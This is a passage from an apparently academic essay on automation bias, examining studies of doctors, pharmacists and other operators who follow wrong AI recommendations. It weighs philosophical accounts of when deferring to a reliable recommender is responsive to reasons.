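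Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested only whether people defer more to a prediction when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human expert. People who defer too much to both, and to the same degree, would show no automation bias on this test, even if warning signals had little effect on them in either case.

They also tested for "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a person's group. They found it in the second experiment, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. This selectivity shows that people did not accept the advice blindly, but it is not a sign of receptivity, because the stereotype that swayed them was not a reason to believe the advice.

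The civil servants did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran that experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the civil servants' responsiveness to one kind of reason depended on recent events and might weaken as memory of the scandal fades.

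### What separates high rates from low ones

In several of these studies, more experienced operators followed wrong advice less often. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as inexperienced radiologists did. More experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI's prediction. A 2025 review also found weaker automation bias among experts doing their own work. An expert is more likely to have her own view before she considers the advice, and to see why a particular detail conflicts with it.

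Experience is no guarantee, though, since even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Knowing about AI is also different from knowing the task. Qazi and colleagues' doctors had just taken a course on evaluating AI output, and faulty suggestions still appear to have misled some of them. (The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped.)

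Experts can also gain less from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models made less experienced doctors more accurate at diagnosing rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' diagnoses. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Specialists may have had little to learn from the models, or they may have discounted advice that would have helped them. A low rate of following wrong advice is evidence of receptivity only if the same people accept correct advice when they need it. The pathologists' results are encouraging, because their estimates were more accurate overall with the AI than without it.

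The studies also differed in whether participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice. The cadets and the public did, and the program reminded them of their first answer before they decided whether to change it. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle. Only people who already have an answer can notice that the advice conflicts with it, and that conflict is a reason to look again.

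It is hard to say how much this matters, because recording a first answer also changes what researchers can count. In the aircraft and pathology experiments, an error counted only if someone changed a right answer to a wrong one. Shaw and Nave's 80% includes people who would have been wrong without the chatbot. Counting only changes from right to wrong lowers their figure to about 27%, much closer to the 18% for the public in the aircraft task. The pathologists also had a low rate of these errors, even though their first judgments were two weeks old and they probably remembered few of the figures.

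The effort needed to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion labelled as coming from AI when correcting it took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI were also less likely to correct it. Extra effort could reduce corrections in two ways. A person may see the mistake and leave it because fixing it is a nuisance, which is a failure of reactivity. Or she may look less carefully because finding a mistake would make work for her, and so never recognise the reason to correct the label.

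Such costs need not be decisive. The Allegheny call workers departed from wrong scores more often even when they had to persuade a supervisor.

Paying people for accuracy and giving them feedback seems to help them reject wrong advice. In their third study, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each right answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others. They also rejected fewer of its right answers (8% compared with 12%), so they were not simply more suspicious of it. Their d′, a measure of how well they told wrong answers from right ones, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 among the others. Payment alone may not be enough, since the participants in Klingbeil and colleagues' game also had money at stake. Shaw and Nave's feedback may have helped by giving people direct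 evidence that the chatbot made mistakes.

Time pressure has had little effect on how often people follow wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's second study, people accepted 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers with a 30-second limit on each puzzle and 75% without one. The limit did lower the share of puzzles they solved correctly without the chatbot, from 47% to 33%. Together with the pathologists' results, this suggests that time pressure can harm a decision without making the operator defer more often. However, a countdown on a screen is a mild form of time pressure, and Rosbach and colleagues point out that in a real laboratory the pressure usually comes from the number of samples waiting.

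The remaining difference is in the advice itself. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that the format of a model's advice had a large effect on doctors' accuracy in radiology. Neither a plain answer nor a list of possible diagnoses made them reliably more accurate than doctors without advice. That result covers advice in general, and doctors may respond differently to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested the common worry that chatbots' fluent, assured prose makes their errors harder to resist.

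The kind of mistake probably affects an operator's response at least as much as the wording does. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answer that each puzzle tempts people to give, along with an argument for it. The wrong risk scores in Allegheny County came from a technical fault, so a score could plainly contradict what a caller had just described. A pharmacist who uses the same software and pays the same attention to every dose might reject nearly all tenfold overdoses but approve most doses that are 30% too high. If her hospital replaced software that makes crude mistakes with software that makes subtle ones, she would approve a larger share of the wrong doses, even though her ability to recognise reasons had not changed.

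## Whether responsiveness is lost or only blocked

Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers when they received feedback and payment for accuracy. These incentives didn't teach them arithmetic, so they could presumably have spotted many of those mistakes without them. Perhaps operators who follow wrong advice are still able to recognize its errors, but something in the situation stops them from using that ability.

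Philosophers call this masking, a term Mark Johnston introduced in a 1992 paper on colour. A glass packed in polystyrene will survive a fall because the packing masks its fragility, but the glass is as fragile as before. Toughening it in a furnace would remove the fragility.

The difference matters because Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires people to have a capacity, even if they fail to use it. If the software only masked the pharmacist's receptivity, as packing masks a glass's fragility, she still had it when she approved the child's dose, and she can be responsible for not using it. If months of working with the software had destroyed it, she no longer met the theory's condition for responsibility. Someone who follows Vargas in judging people by how they respond in their actual circumstances will care less about the difference, because the pharmacist won't notice the child's age in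 either case.

The usual evidence for masking is that a small change in conditions makes people notice contrary reasons again. But a test can create the ability it seems to reveal. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that detects any touch and instantly makes the wire live, so everyone who tests it gets a shock even though it was dead until they touched it. A change in an operator's conditions could likewise create responsiveness, by giving her information she lacked or by making her decide through a different process. It could also make her more reluctant to agree with the machine, whether or not the machine is right.

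### Having to answer for accuracy

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions than when they were accountable only for the tracking task or for nothing.

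This is fairly good evidence for masking. Being held accountable gave people no information about any particular event, so those who caught more of the errors presumably used skills they already had. Having someone to answer to was not enough, because people accountable for tracking had that too and did not show the same benefit. The benefit seems to have depended on what accountability led people to pay attention to.

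Accountability gave people a new reason to check, since they might have to justify their mistakes, but what they found by checking had been available all along. Fischer and Ravizza's test also allows for new reasons, though one could still object that checking a recommendation and accepting it unchecked are different kinds of mechanism.

Accountability has not had a reliable effect, however. It made no significant difference to the airline pilots whom Mosier and colleagues studied in 1998. *Check the box!* (2023) also tested it, in an experiment at the University of Graz where 93 people, most of them psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the researchers had made the dashboard overrate two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrate one whose academic title it failed to recognise. One group read that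 European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. That group reported feeling more responsible than the control group, but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants.

The researchers suggest that accountability may help only when people answer for how they decide, not for the outcome. This fits badly with their own experiment, in which they told participants to expect questions about their reasoning, and with the 2000 experiment, in which answering for accuracy was enough to help. They also suggest, more plausibly, that the control group may have felt accountable too, because people in a laboratory expect to be evaluated anyway.

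Accountability may also make people consider more information without making them better at judging it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, who found that irrelevant details influenced accountable people more. A pharmacist who expects to explain her decision might read the whole chart and still give the child's age too little weight.

### Deciding before the advice appears

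Another approach is to make operators form their own judgment first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The three designs made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. People using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who were shown a suggestion with an explanation. But people tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and those who benefited were mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking.

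If the pharmacist had to write down a dose before the software displayed one, she would probably notice that the patient was four. That would confirm that she can work out a child's dose unaided, but not that the process she actually used, reading a chart with a recommendation already on the screen, could have led her to notice the age. The new procedure may have replaced that process with a better one, much as Martin's device makes the dead wire live. A hospital would have good reason to adopt the procedure either way.

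Someone who describes the operator's mechanism broadly, as deliberation about doses, could reply that her unaided competence is the capacity in question and that the recommendation only blocks it. The experiments in which people decide before seeing the recommendation cannot settle this, because they change the order of events as well as removing the advice from the first judgment.

A later trial also raises doubts about whether deciding first makes people better at recognising bad advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to record provisional findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer may therefore make people less responsive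 to good reasons for changing it as well as bad ones.

### Warnings and explanations

*Check the box!* also tested a warning. A third group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. On the first job, they opened an average of 15 pages of detail about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8 in the control group. On the second job, the two groups differed significantly only in their use of transcripts in which applicants answered a chatbot's questions about their personality. The warned group spent 32 seconds on these, compared with 15. But the dashboard's mistakes showed up in the applicants' professional backgrounds, so some of the extra checking was of the wrong information.

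The warned participants did not choose significantly better applicants. They picked an average of 4.39 suitable people out of five for each of the two jobs, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. Scores this close to the maximum left little room for improvement. Across all three groups, people who looked more thoroughly at the applicants' backgrounds chose better (correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5), but this might be because more capable or motivated people do both.

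The warning did raise people's ratings of their own decisions, from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 5. Two of the four questions behind this rating asked how thoroughly they had considered the information, and the other two asked whether they had invited the most suitable applicants. The higher score partly reflects the extra checking they did, but an employer who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the warning had also improved the selection.

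Even if a warning worked, that would be weaker evidence for masking than if accountability worked, because a warning gives people information about the system that they may not have had.

Explanations change the evidence even more. If the dosing software displayed its calculation, the pharmacist might see the 40-kilogram figure and realise at once that it was wrong. Or she might check the multiplication, find it correct, and feel reassured. Jovchevski and colleagues report that explanations do not systematically make people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and sometimes make them more likely to, citing a 2023 study by Mor Vered and colleagues among other work.

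In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) investigated why explanations can both help and harm. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI's estimate, which the researchers had manipulated to be right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw how the car's features had affected the estimate. Afterwards, everyone rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

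People who found the AI more transparent tended to trust its competence more and assign it more responsibility. Those who trusted it more or assigned it more responsibility tended to switch more often from a right answer to a wrong one. But among people with similar levels of both, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches. In the researchers' model, transparency has a direct effect of −0.26 on these switches and an indirect effect of +0.43 through trust and responsibility, for a total of +0.17. The researchers found no comparable pattern for switches from wrong to right.

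In the experiment by Matschak and colleagues, people who trusted the AI followed more of its mistakes, but the experiment does not establish that the explanations themselves led anyone astray. The correlation between seeing explanations and making wrong switches was only 0.105, which could well be chance in a sample of 200 (p is about 0.14). The finding about trust also has a limitation. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, and people rated the AI after finishing the task, so someone who had followed it several times may have called it competent to justify having done so.

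### Defeaters and reflection machines

A general warning applies equally to every recommendation, so it does not help an operator pick out the wrong ones. In *Design for Operator Contestability* (2025), Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman propose that systems include "defeaters", which are signals that a particular output may be unreliable. The idea develops their earlier work on how to design the arrangements around an algorithm so that people who depend on its output decide well.

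Jovchevski and colleagues describe two types of defeater. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data or processing behind a recommendation. In the pharmacy, it might be a note that someone typed in the weight by hand without recording a unit. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as a message that a typical four-year-old weighs about 16 kilograms. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias because they can highlight the contrary evidence.

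The case for defeaters is still largely theoretical. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many defeaters could leave the operator doing the whole job herself, or lead her to dismiss them as a formality. They leave it to researchers in each field to find the right number.

Experiments with alerts suggest that operators can also rely too much on a defeater, which is itself an automated cue. A pharmacist could reject a correct dose because of a mistaken defeater, much as Lyell and colleagues' medical students withheld a safe medicine after a false alarm. She could also assume that a dose without a defeater must be safe. If she caught the child's overdose because a message prompted her to check the weight, she might just have been deferring to a different part of the software. An experimenter could test this by varying the strength of the evidence in the defeaters and seeing whether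 operators relied less on the weak ones.

Reflection machines, which Pim Haselager and colleagues have developed for medical decisions, prompt the operator to question a recommendation. They might ask why the system made it, whether another interpretation is possible, or what it may have overlooked. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people are less likely to defer to such a tool because it does not output facts. But one of their examples is a machine that points out inconsistencies in the data, which comes close to telling the operator where the mistake is. Even a question can suggest a mistake if the machine asks it only when something looks wrong. If it asks the same question every time, operators may stop thinking about it. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive did not help Skitka's participants.

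Jovchevski and colleagues hope unpredictable follow-up questions would keep people engaged. They admit that reflection takes time some operators don't have, and that over long use a person and a chatbot may adapt to each other until the questions become superficial. The evidence they cite is promising but indirect. It includes a 2025 study of nudges against automation bias, which used a test of reflective thinking, and a 2026 study of a chatbot that asked university students Socratic questions. Neither shows how such questions affect a pharmacist or doctor who uses the same system every day.

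A reflection machine could still be an unusually clean test for masking. Suppose it asked "Is anything unusual about this patient?" on every order, whether the recommended dose was right or wrong. The question would contain no information about the child. If it made the pharmacist notice the child's age, and she didn't also start rejecting correct doses, then she already had the ability and needed only a prompt to use it.

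Better decisions alone would not show that an operator is receptive to reasons, because a system can improve decisions without the operator noticing anything. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An interface listed six possible actions each time, and a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Only the people with a single available action decided more accurately than the others, and they felt less responsible when the drone crashed. The system had made the right choice for them, so their better results are not evidence either way about their receptivity.

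### Loss of skill

The experiments on accountability, warnings and explanations tested people in a single session, so they could not detect the loss of an ability over months. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the video. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the system was in place, they used it for some examinations and not for others.

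Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant and persisted when the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

If AI use caused the fall, it made the doctors worse at finding adenomas unaided, which they must do when the AI misses one. An unmarked adenoma is a reason to disagree with the system when it marks nothing, and a doctor who can no longer spot the adenoma unaided cannot recognise that reason.

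But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. Patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The doctors were also busier. The four centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the centres had it. This could be chance, but it would be a little surprising if the patients and working conditions had stayed the same, because randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection.

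The fall in detection could mean that the doctors had lost skill, that something kept them from using it, or some of each. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively without AI. Jovchevski and colleagues add that people who rarely work without a system may lose confidence in their own judgment, which could make them slower to act on what they see. Either problem might disappear after a few weeks without AI, or after someone reminded the doctors to search more actively. Budzyń and colleagues did not follow the doctors through a period without AI to see whether their detection recovered, so we can't tell how much of the fall was lost skill.

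### Awareness as a legal safeguard

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. It also requires that they be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. High-risk uses include recruitment and decisions about public benefits.

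The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these uses. Amendments have postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind the providers of such systems.

The evidence only modestly supports relying on awareness. The closest match to what Article 14 describes is Skitka's training on errors of omission and commission. It reduced only commission errors, and people still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives. The warning in *Check the box!* increased checking without improving choices, though it concerned the system's errors rather than people's tendency to rely on the system. Many of Manzey and colleagues' participants followed a wrong diagnosis despite explicit instructions to check. Experiencing a real failure during training seems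 to change behaviour more than being told that failures happen.

Knowing about the bias also doesn't tell an operator when it is affecting her. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, most of the people who checked everything and still made the wrong diagnosis believed that the readings agreed with the recommendation. They could have agreed with everything in a lecture on automation bias and still seen no reason to apply it to that diagnosis. A notice on the pharmacy's login screen would have the same problem, because the pharmacist would have to remember it when the child's dose looked ordinary to her.

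## When deferring to a recommender is itself responsive to reasons

Some operators who notice a sign that the recommender is wrong still have a good reason to follow it, because it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose the dosing software judges 95% of orders correctly, and a pharmacist working alone judges 85% correctly. If she goes with her own view whenever they disagree, she will be right 85% of the time. Settling each disagreement with a coin toss would raise that to 90%, and always following the software would raise it to 95%.

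Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this the track-record argument. If it is sound, an operator who defers may be responding to a good reason, the software's record, so her deference alone does not show that she has lost her receptivity to reasons. But the argument doesn't settle what she should do with the contrary sign she has noticed.

### Letting advice replace one's own reasons

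The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential answer for laws and orders. McMyler (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* that, on Raz's account, someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that apply to you by following their directives than by weighing those reasons yourself. Their directive then replaces some of your own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. It is supposed to reflect those reasons already, so weighing them again would count them twice.

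Raz calls a directive of this kind a pre-emptive reason. It is both a reason to do what the authority requires and a "second-order" reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Those other reasons keep their full weight, and people may still think about them. A pharmacist who treated the software's recommendations this way could notice that the patient is four, conclude that the dose looks far too high, and approve it anyway. Her receptivity to reasons would be intact, but she would have decided in advance not to act on what she noticed.

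Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she writes that the fact that an authority believes something replaces my other reasons for or against believing it. This is justified if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out myself. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, she writes that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. She applies the account to thermometers and GPS devices, so it should also cover dosing software.

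Taken strictly, this means that the pharmacist should stop counting the child's age among her reasons once the software has recommended a dose. But she is justified in deferring only while she can judge that the software is more likely to be right than she is, and the child's age might change that judgment for this order. If Zagzebski allows the age to play this role, strong evidence against the dose still counts, though indirectly. If only the software's general record matters, nothing on the chart could count against even an absurd dose.

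McMyler doubts that a reason for belief can be pre-emptive. A reason to believe that a dose is safe has to bear on whether it is safe, and a reason for ignoring the patient's age does not. If he is right, the pharmacist can resolve to approve whatever the software recommends, but that resolution gives her no reason to believe the dose is safe despite the patient's age.

### Treating advice as evidence

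On the rival view, people should treat a reliable adviser's word as strong evidence and add it to their own. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger argues that replacing all of one's reasons with the authority's belief has problematic results. Lange thinks the usual objections to replacement apply more strongly to AI systems. A doctor who drops her own medical reasons and follows an unexplained output gets no new medical reasons to replace them. Users may also assume that a successful system has already considered whatever they have noticed. And a human expert may hesitate when a case is beyond her competence, whereas the dosing software displays wrong doses the same way as right ones.

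Lange proposes that people defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but withhold or revisit their deference in any of four circumstances:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

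The child's age meets the fourth condition, because the software never compares weight with age. But the pharmacist has to know or at least suspect this. If she assumes the software has allowed for age, she could follow Lange's rule and still approve the overdose. The rule also doesn't specify how strong the new evidence must be to outweigh the system's record.

Stephen Perry suggests a position between the two views in *Second-Order Reasons* (1989). He argues that people in institutions commonly rely on second-order reasons that still let them consider the underlying reasons, and that doing this requires some familiarity with the underlying reasons. A rule to approve the software's dose unless something on the chart is seriously wrong would fit. The pharmacist would not weigh every order afresh, but she would need to be able to recognize a serious problem.

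Philosophers also disagree about whether AI systems can be authorities. Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that no AI system has genuine expertise, and that such systems have at most a weak authority in certain contexts. They deny that a system's high accuracy obliges people to rely on it. Lange is more willing to call AI systems authorities but thinks few current ones would easily qualify. On the evidence view, this dispute matters less than it seems, since a thermometer's reading is good evidence whether or not the thermometer is an authority.

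### How strong a contrary sign has to be

An operator can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to weigh a sign that a recommendation is wrong against the recommender's record. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time. Before she notices anything else, the odds that its recommendation is right are 19 to 1. She then sees a sign that is ten times as likely to appear when the aid is wrong as when it is right. Dividing the odds by ten leaves 1.9 to 1, or about a 66% chance that the recommendation is right, so she should still follow it. If the sign is instead 50 times as likely when the aid is wrong, the odds fall to 0.38 to 1, or about a 28% chance, and she should reject the recommendation.

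In 10,000 orders, the aid would be right on 9,500 and wrong on 500. Suppose the weaker sign appears on 40% of the wrong ones (200) and 4% of the right ones (380). An operator who follows the aid on all 580 is doing the best she can with that evidence. She also makes 200 commission errors, each despite a visible contrary sign. An experimenter who counted only her errors would conclude that she was badly biased.

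This calculation assumes that following a wrong recommendation is exactly as bad as rejecting a right one. When the costs differ, she should follow the aid as long as

L < O × R / F

where L is how many times likelier the sign is when the aid is wrong, O is the odds that the aid is right before she sees the sign, R is the cost of rejecting a right recommendation, and F is the cost of following a wrong one. With equal costs, the break-even point is 19. If following a wrong recommendation is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, it drops to 1.9, and the tenfold sign is more than enough to justify rejection. In an emergency where rejecting a right instruction is the worse mistake by the same factor, the sign would have to be 190 times likelier.

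If following a wrong recommendation is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even point falls below one, and the operator should not follow the aid even without a contrary sign. A pharmacist is often in that position, because rejecting a right dose usually leads to a phone call, while approving a wrong one can kill a child. For her, 95% accuracy does not justify approving orders unread. If the software were right 99.9% of the time and an overdose were 100 times as bad as a delay, the break-even point would be about ten.

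The accuracy figure must also apply to the case at hand. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina imagines someone who relies on a classifier to decide whether to adopt an animal she cannot see. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's classifier, it recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Its high success rate holds only for pictures composed like the ones its developers used to build it. The person doesn't know this, so the published figure makes her too confident in the classifier's answer about this animal.

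The strength of the sign depends on what the aid already accounts for. If the software had used the child's age properly in calculating the dose, an unusual age would be little or no evidence that the dose was wrong. This is a Bayesian reason for Lange's fourth condition.

### When deference should end

These calculations suggest that deference is responsive to reasons if strong enough contrary evidence would end it, and if the threshold is roughly right given the recommender's reliability and the stakes. It need only be roughly right because no pharmacist calculates odds at the counter. If the ideal threshold is 19, an operator who stops deferring at 10 or 30 is doing well. One who would stop only at 5,000 is still receptive to glaring errors but hardly to ordinary ones, and one who stops at 1.1 trusts the recommender too little. An operator who would defer whatever the evidence isn't responsive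 at all, even if the recommender is so good that she rarely goes wrong.

One decision can't show how strong contrary evidence must be before an operator stops following the aid. An operator who would stop at a twentyfold sign and one who would never stop both follow the aid when the sign is tenfold. Only a test that varies the strength of the contrary evidence could distinguish them.

The child's age and weight are much stronger evidence than a sign that is ten times more likely when the dose is wrong. A chart that gives a four-year-old's weight as 40 kilograms almost always contains an error, so this combination may be hundreds of times more likely when the dose is wrong. A pharmacist who noticed it, understood it and still deferred could not defend her decision by citing the software's 95% accuracy.

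Skitka's students had even stronger evidence available, because she had told them the gauges were always accurate. Such a gauge contradicts the aid only when the aid is wrong, so no record of reliability on the aid's part could outweigh the gauge reading. A student who read the gauge, saw the contradiction and obeyed the aid would fail the criterion outright.

The calculation is different for students who never looked at the gauges. The aid gave 94 instructions and six were wrong, so checking every one would have exposed an error about once in 16 checks. Each glance took attention from the joystick task, so checking was worthwhile if a mistake did at least 16 times as much harm as a glance. But the aid didn't improve students' performance on that task, so they seem to have gained little by not looking. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, which should have made them more willing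 to check. Their deference looks poorly judged, though less clearly so than if they had seen the gauges and ignored them.

### Reasons about the case and reasons about the recommender

An operator deciding whether to defer can respond to reasons about the case, such as the child's age, and to reasons about the recommender, such as a recall notice for the software. She might be sensitive to one kind and not the other. The West Point cadets, for instance, took more advice from a system after hearing that it had been extensively tested, but this does not show that they examined the aircraft more carefully.

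Responding to reasons about the recommender includes learning from its mistakes. Suppose the pharmacist's trust rests on a record of 95 right recommendations and five wrong ones. She then checks ten more and finds five wrong. The record is now 100 right and 10 wrong, so the odds that a recommendation is right have fallen from 19:1 to 10:1. A tenfold sign against the recommendation, which she could previously discount, now leaves her with even odds. Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar point without numbers. They accept that a person can reasonably keep trusting a system after an isolated error. But if she repeatedly gives up correct judgments for the system's wrong ones and never adjusts her trust, they think there is reason to question whether she is exercising her capacity to revise her beliefs.

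A pharmacist who would stop deferring after a recall notice, but never because of anything on a chart, is receptive to some reasons. By Todd and Tognazzini's standard, this is the wrong kind of receptivity for this approval, because she could not have recognised the reason that was actually there.

Moral reasons raise a further difficulty. Kozlovski discusses an example from Kevin Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects a job applicant called April on a hiring system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but because it is accredited, Herbert justifiably believes that it isn't. It doesn't explain its recommendations, so he can say why he followed it but not why April should have been turned down. Kozlovski compares him to a messenger delivering a verdict.

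Herbert might pass the criterion for responsive deference. He had no sign that the recommendation was wrong, and he might have stopped deferring if the system had lost its accreditation. But nothing about April influenced him. Tracking requires a response to the moral reasons of the case, and his good reason for trusting the software does not provide one.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that operators in high-stakes decisions have a duty to answer with reasons about the case. On their view, an operator who had evidence against a recommendation can't justify following it just by saying that the system has usually been reliable. Institutions keep a person in the process so that someone will treat the recommendation as open to challenge. The operator may still follow it, but only after reflecting critically on what she is about to do.

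The argument is less convincing for the pharmacist than for Herbert. If she defers because the software harms fewer children than she would, she is acting out of concern for children, which is a moral reason. The software's record measures what matters most about a dose. A hiring system's record might show how well its recruits performed but not whether it treated applicants fairly. A benefits system could identify ineligible claimants with 95% accuracy, but that wouldn't show whether an official should stop a family's payments in midwinter. Reasons about reliability can therefore be enough only when the record covers the moral reasons at stake. Jovchevski and colleagues concede part of this by accepting that deference may be rational, and human intervention even undesirable, where a system is far better than people at a task they can't check.

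### Low self-confidence

Most people who defer are probably not certain that the recommender is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues consider a similar objection to the idea of strong automation bias, in which a person follows a cue despite having attended to contrary evidence. The pathologists who replaced a correct estimate with the AI's wrong one may have lacked confidence in their own judgment and sensibly trusted the system more. Strong bias would then be limited to people who follow a recommender they are sure is wrong, and a sceptic may doubt that such people exist.

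Jovchevski and colleagues reply that low self-confidence may cause overtrust but has no bearing on how good the system is. In their example, the loan officer doubted his own favourable view of an applicant with an irregular income and accepted the AI's high-risk rating, although he knew about the gap in its data. They consider his deference biased despite his self-doubt.

They also cite a cooperation game run by Klingbeil and colleagues. The AI's advice swayed even players who had judged their partner "very likely" not to cooperate, while a human expert's advice had no significant effect on such players. This is some evidence against the objection, because players who merely doubted their own judgment should also have been open to the expert's advice, unless they thought the AI was a much better judge than the expert.

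The reply shows that self-doubt does not always excuse deference, but it goes too far in treating self-confidence as irrelevant to whether trust is warranted. How much an operator should rely on a system depends partly on how good her own judgment is, since that is the alternative. Suppose the loan officer is right about 70% of such applicants, and his mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. He is then about 2.3 times (70/30) as likely to disagree with the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the odds that it is right when he disagrees are still about 8 to 1. His low confidence is therefore a good reason to defer if it reflects his real record.

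He can infer from what he knows about the data that the AI is probably less accurate for this applicant, but not by how much, so this doesn't settle whether he should defer either. If the AI's accuracy falls to 80%, the odds still favor it by 1.7 to 1 after he disagrees, and he should defer if the two possible errors are equally bad. If its accuracy falls to 60%, the odds are about 0.6 to 1 and he should trust himself. Jovchevski and colleagues call his decision biased if it turns out to be incorrect. But one bad outcome can't show bias, since even sound deference at odds of 1.7 to 1 leads to the wrong decision more than a third of the time.

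They judge the pathologists by outcomes too. They count the 38 changes from right to wrong as overtrust and the 29 from wrong to right as helpful reliance, although a specialist may have reasoned the same way in both cases. Of these changes, 57% were for the worse, which is not reliably different from half. To find out whether a specialist was biased, one would need to know what she saw in the image, how accurate she and the AI usually were on such images, and whether a clearer sign of error would have stopped her from changing her answer.

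### Following advice for fear of sanction

Some people follow a recommender they don't believe. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Doctors face similar pressure from NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. A doctor who prescribes outside its recommendations may be flagged as an overprescriber, which can damage her reputation and even lead to the loss of her licence.

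Strictly speaking, these people are not deferring, because they don't give the recommender's judgment more authority than their own. A doctor who sees that her patient needs a painkiller, but withholds it to protect her licence, has recognised the reason and failed to act on it. This is a failure of reactivity, but she easily meets Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reactivity if she would risk her licence for a patient dying in agony. She would then still be in control of her decision, though the threat to her licence might be a reason to blame her less.

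Her decisions could look just like those of a doctor who overtrusts the system. If the threat makes rejecting a right recommendation ten times as bad for her as following a wrong one, the break-even point moves from 19 to 190, and she will follow recommendations that she thinks are probably wrong. Asking her in confidence what she believes would distinguish her from the trusting doctor. So would removing the threat, which should change her decisions but not the other doctor's.

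The difference may fade with time. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that institutional incentives of this kind can foster uncritical thinking. A doctor who never expects to act on her own assessment has little reason to make one, and after some years she may stop noticing the patients the score gets wrong.

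## When the recommender becomes part of the deciding mechanism

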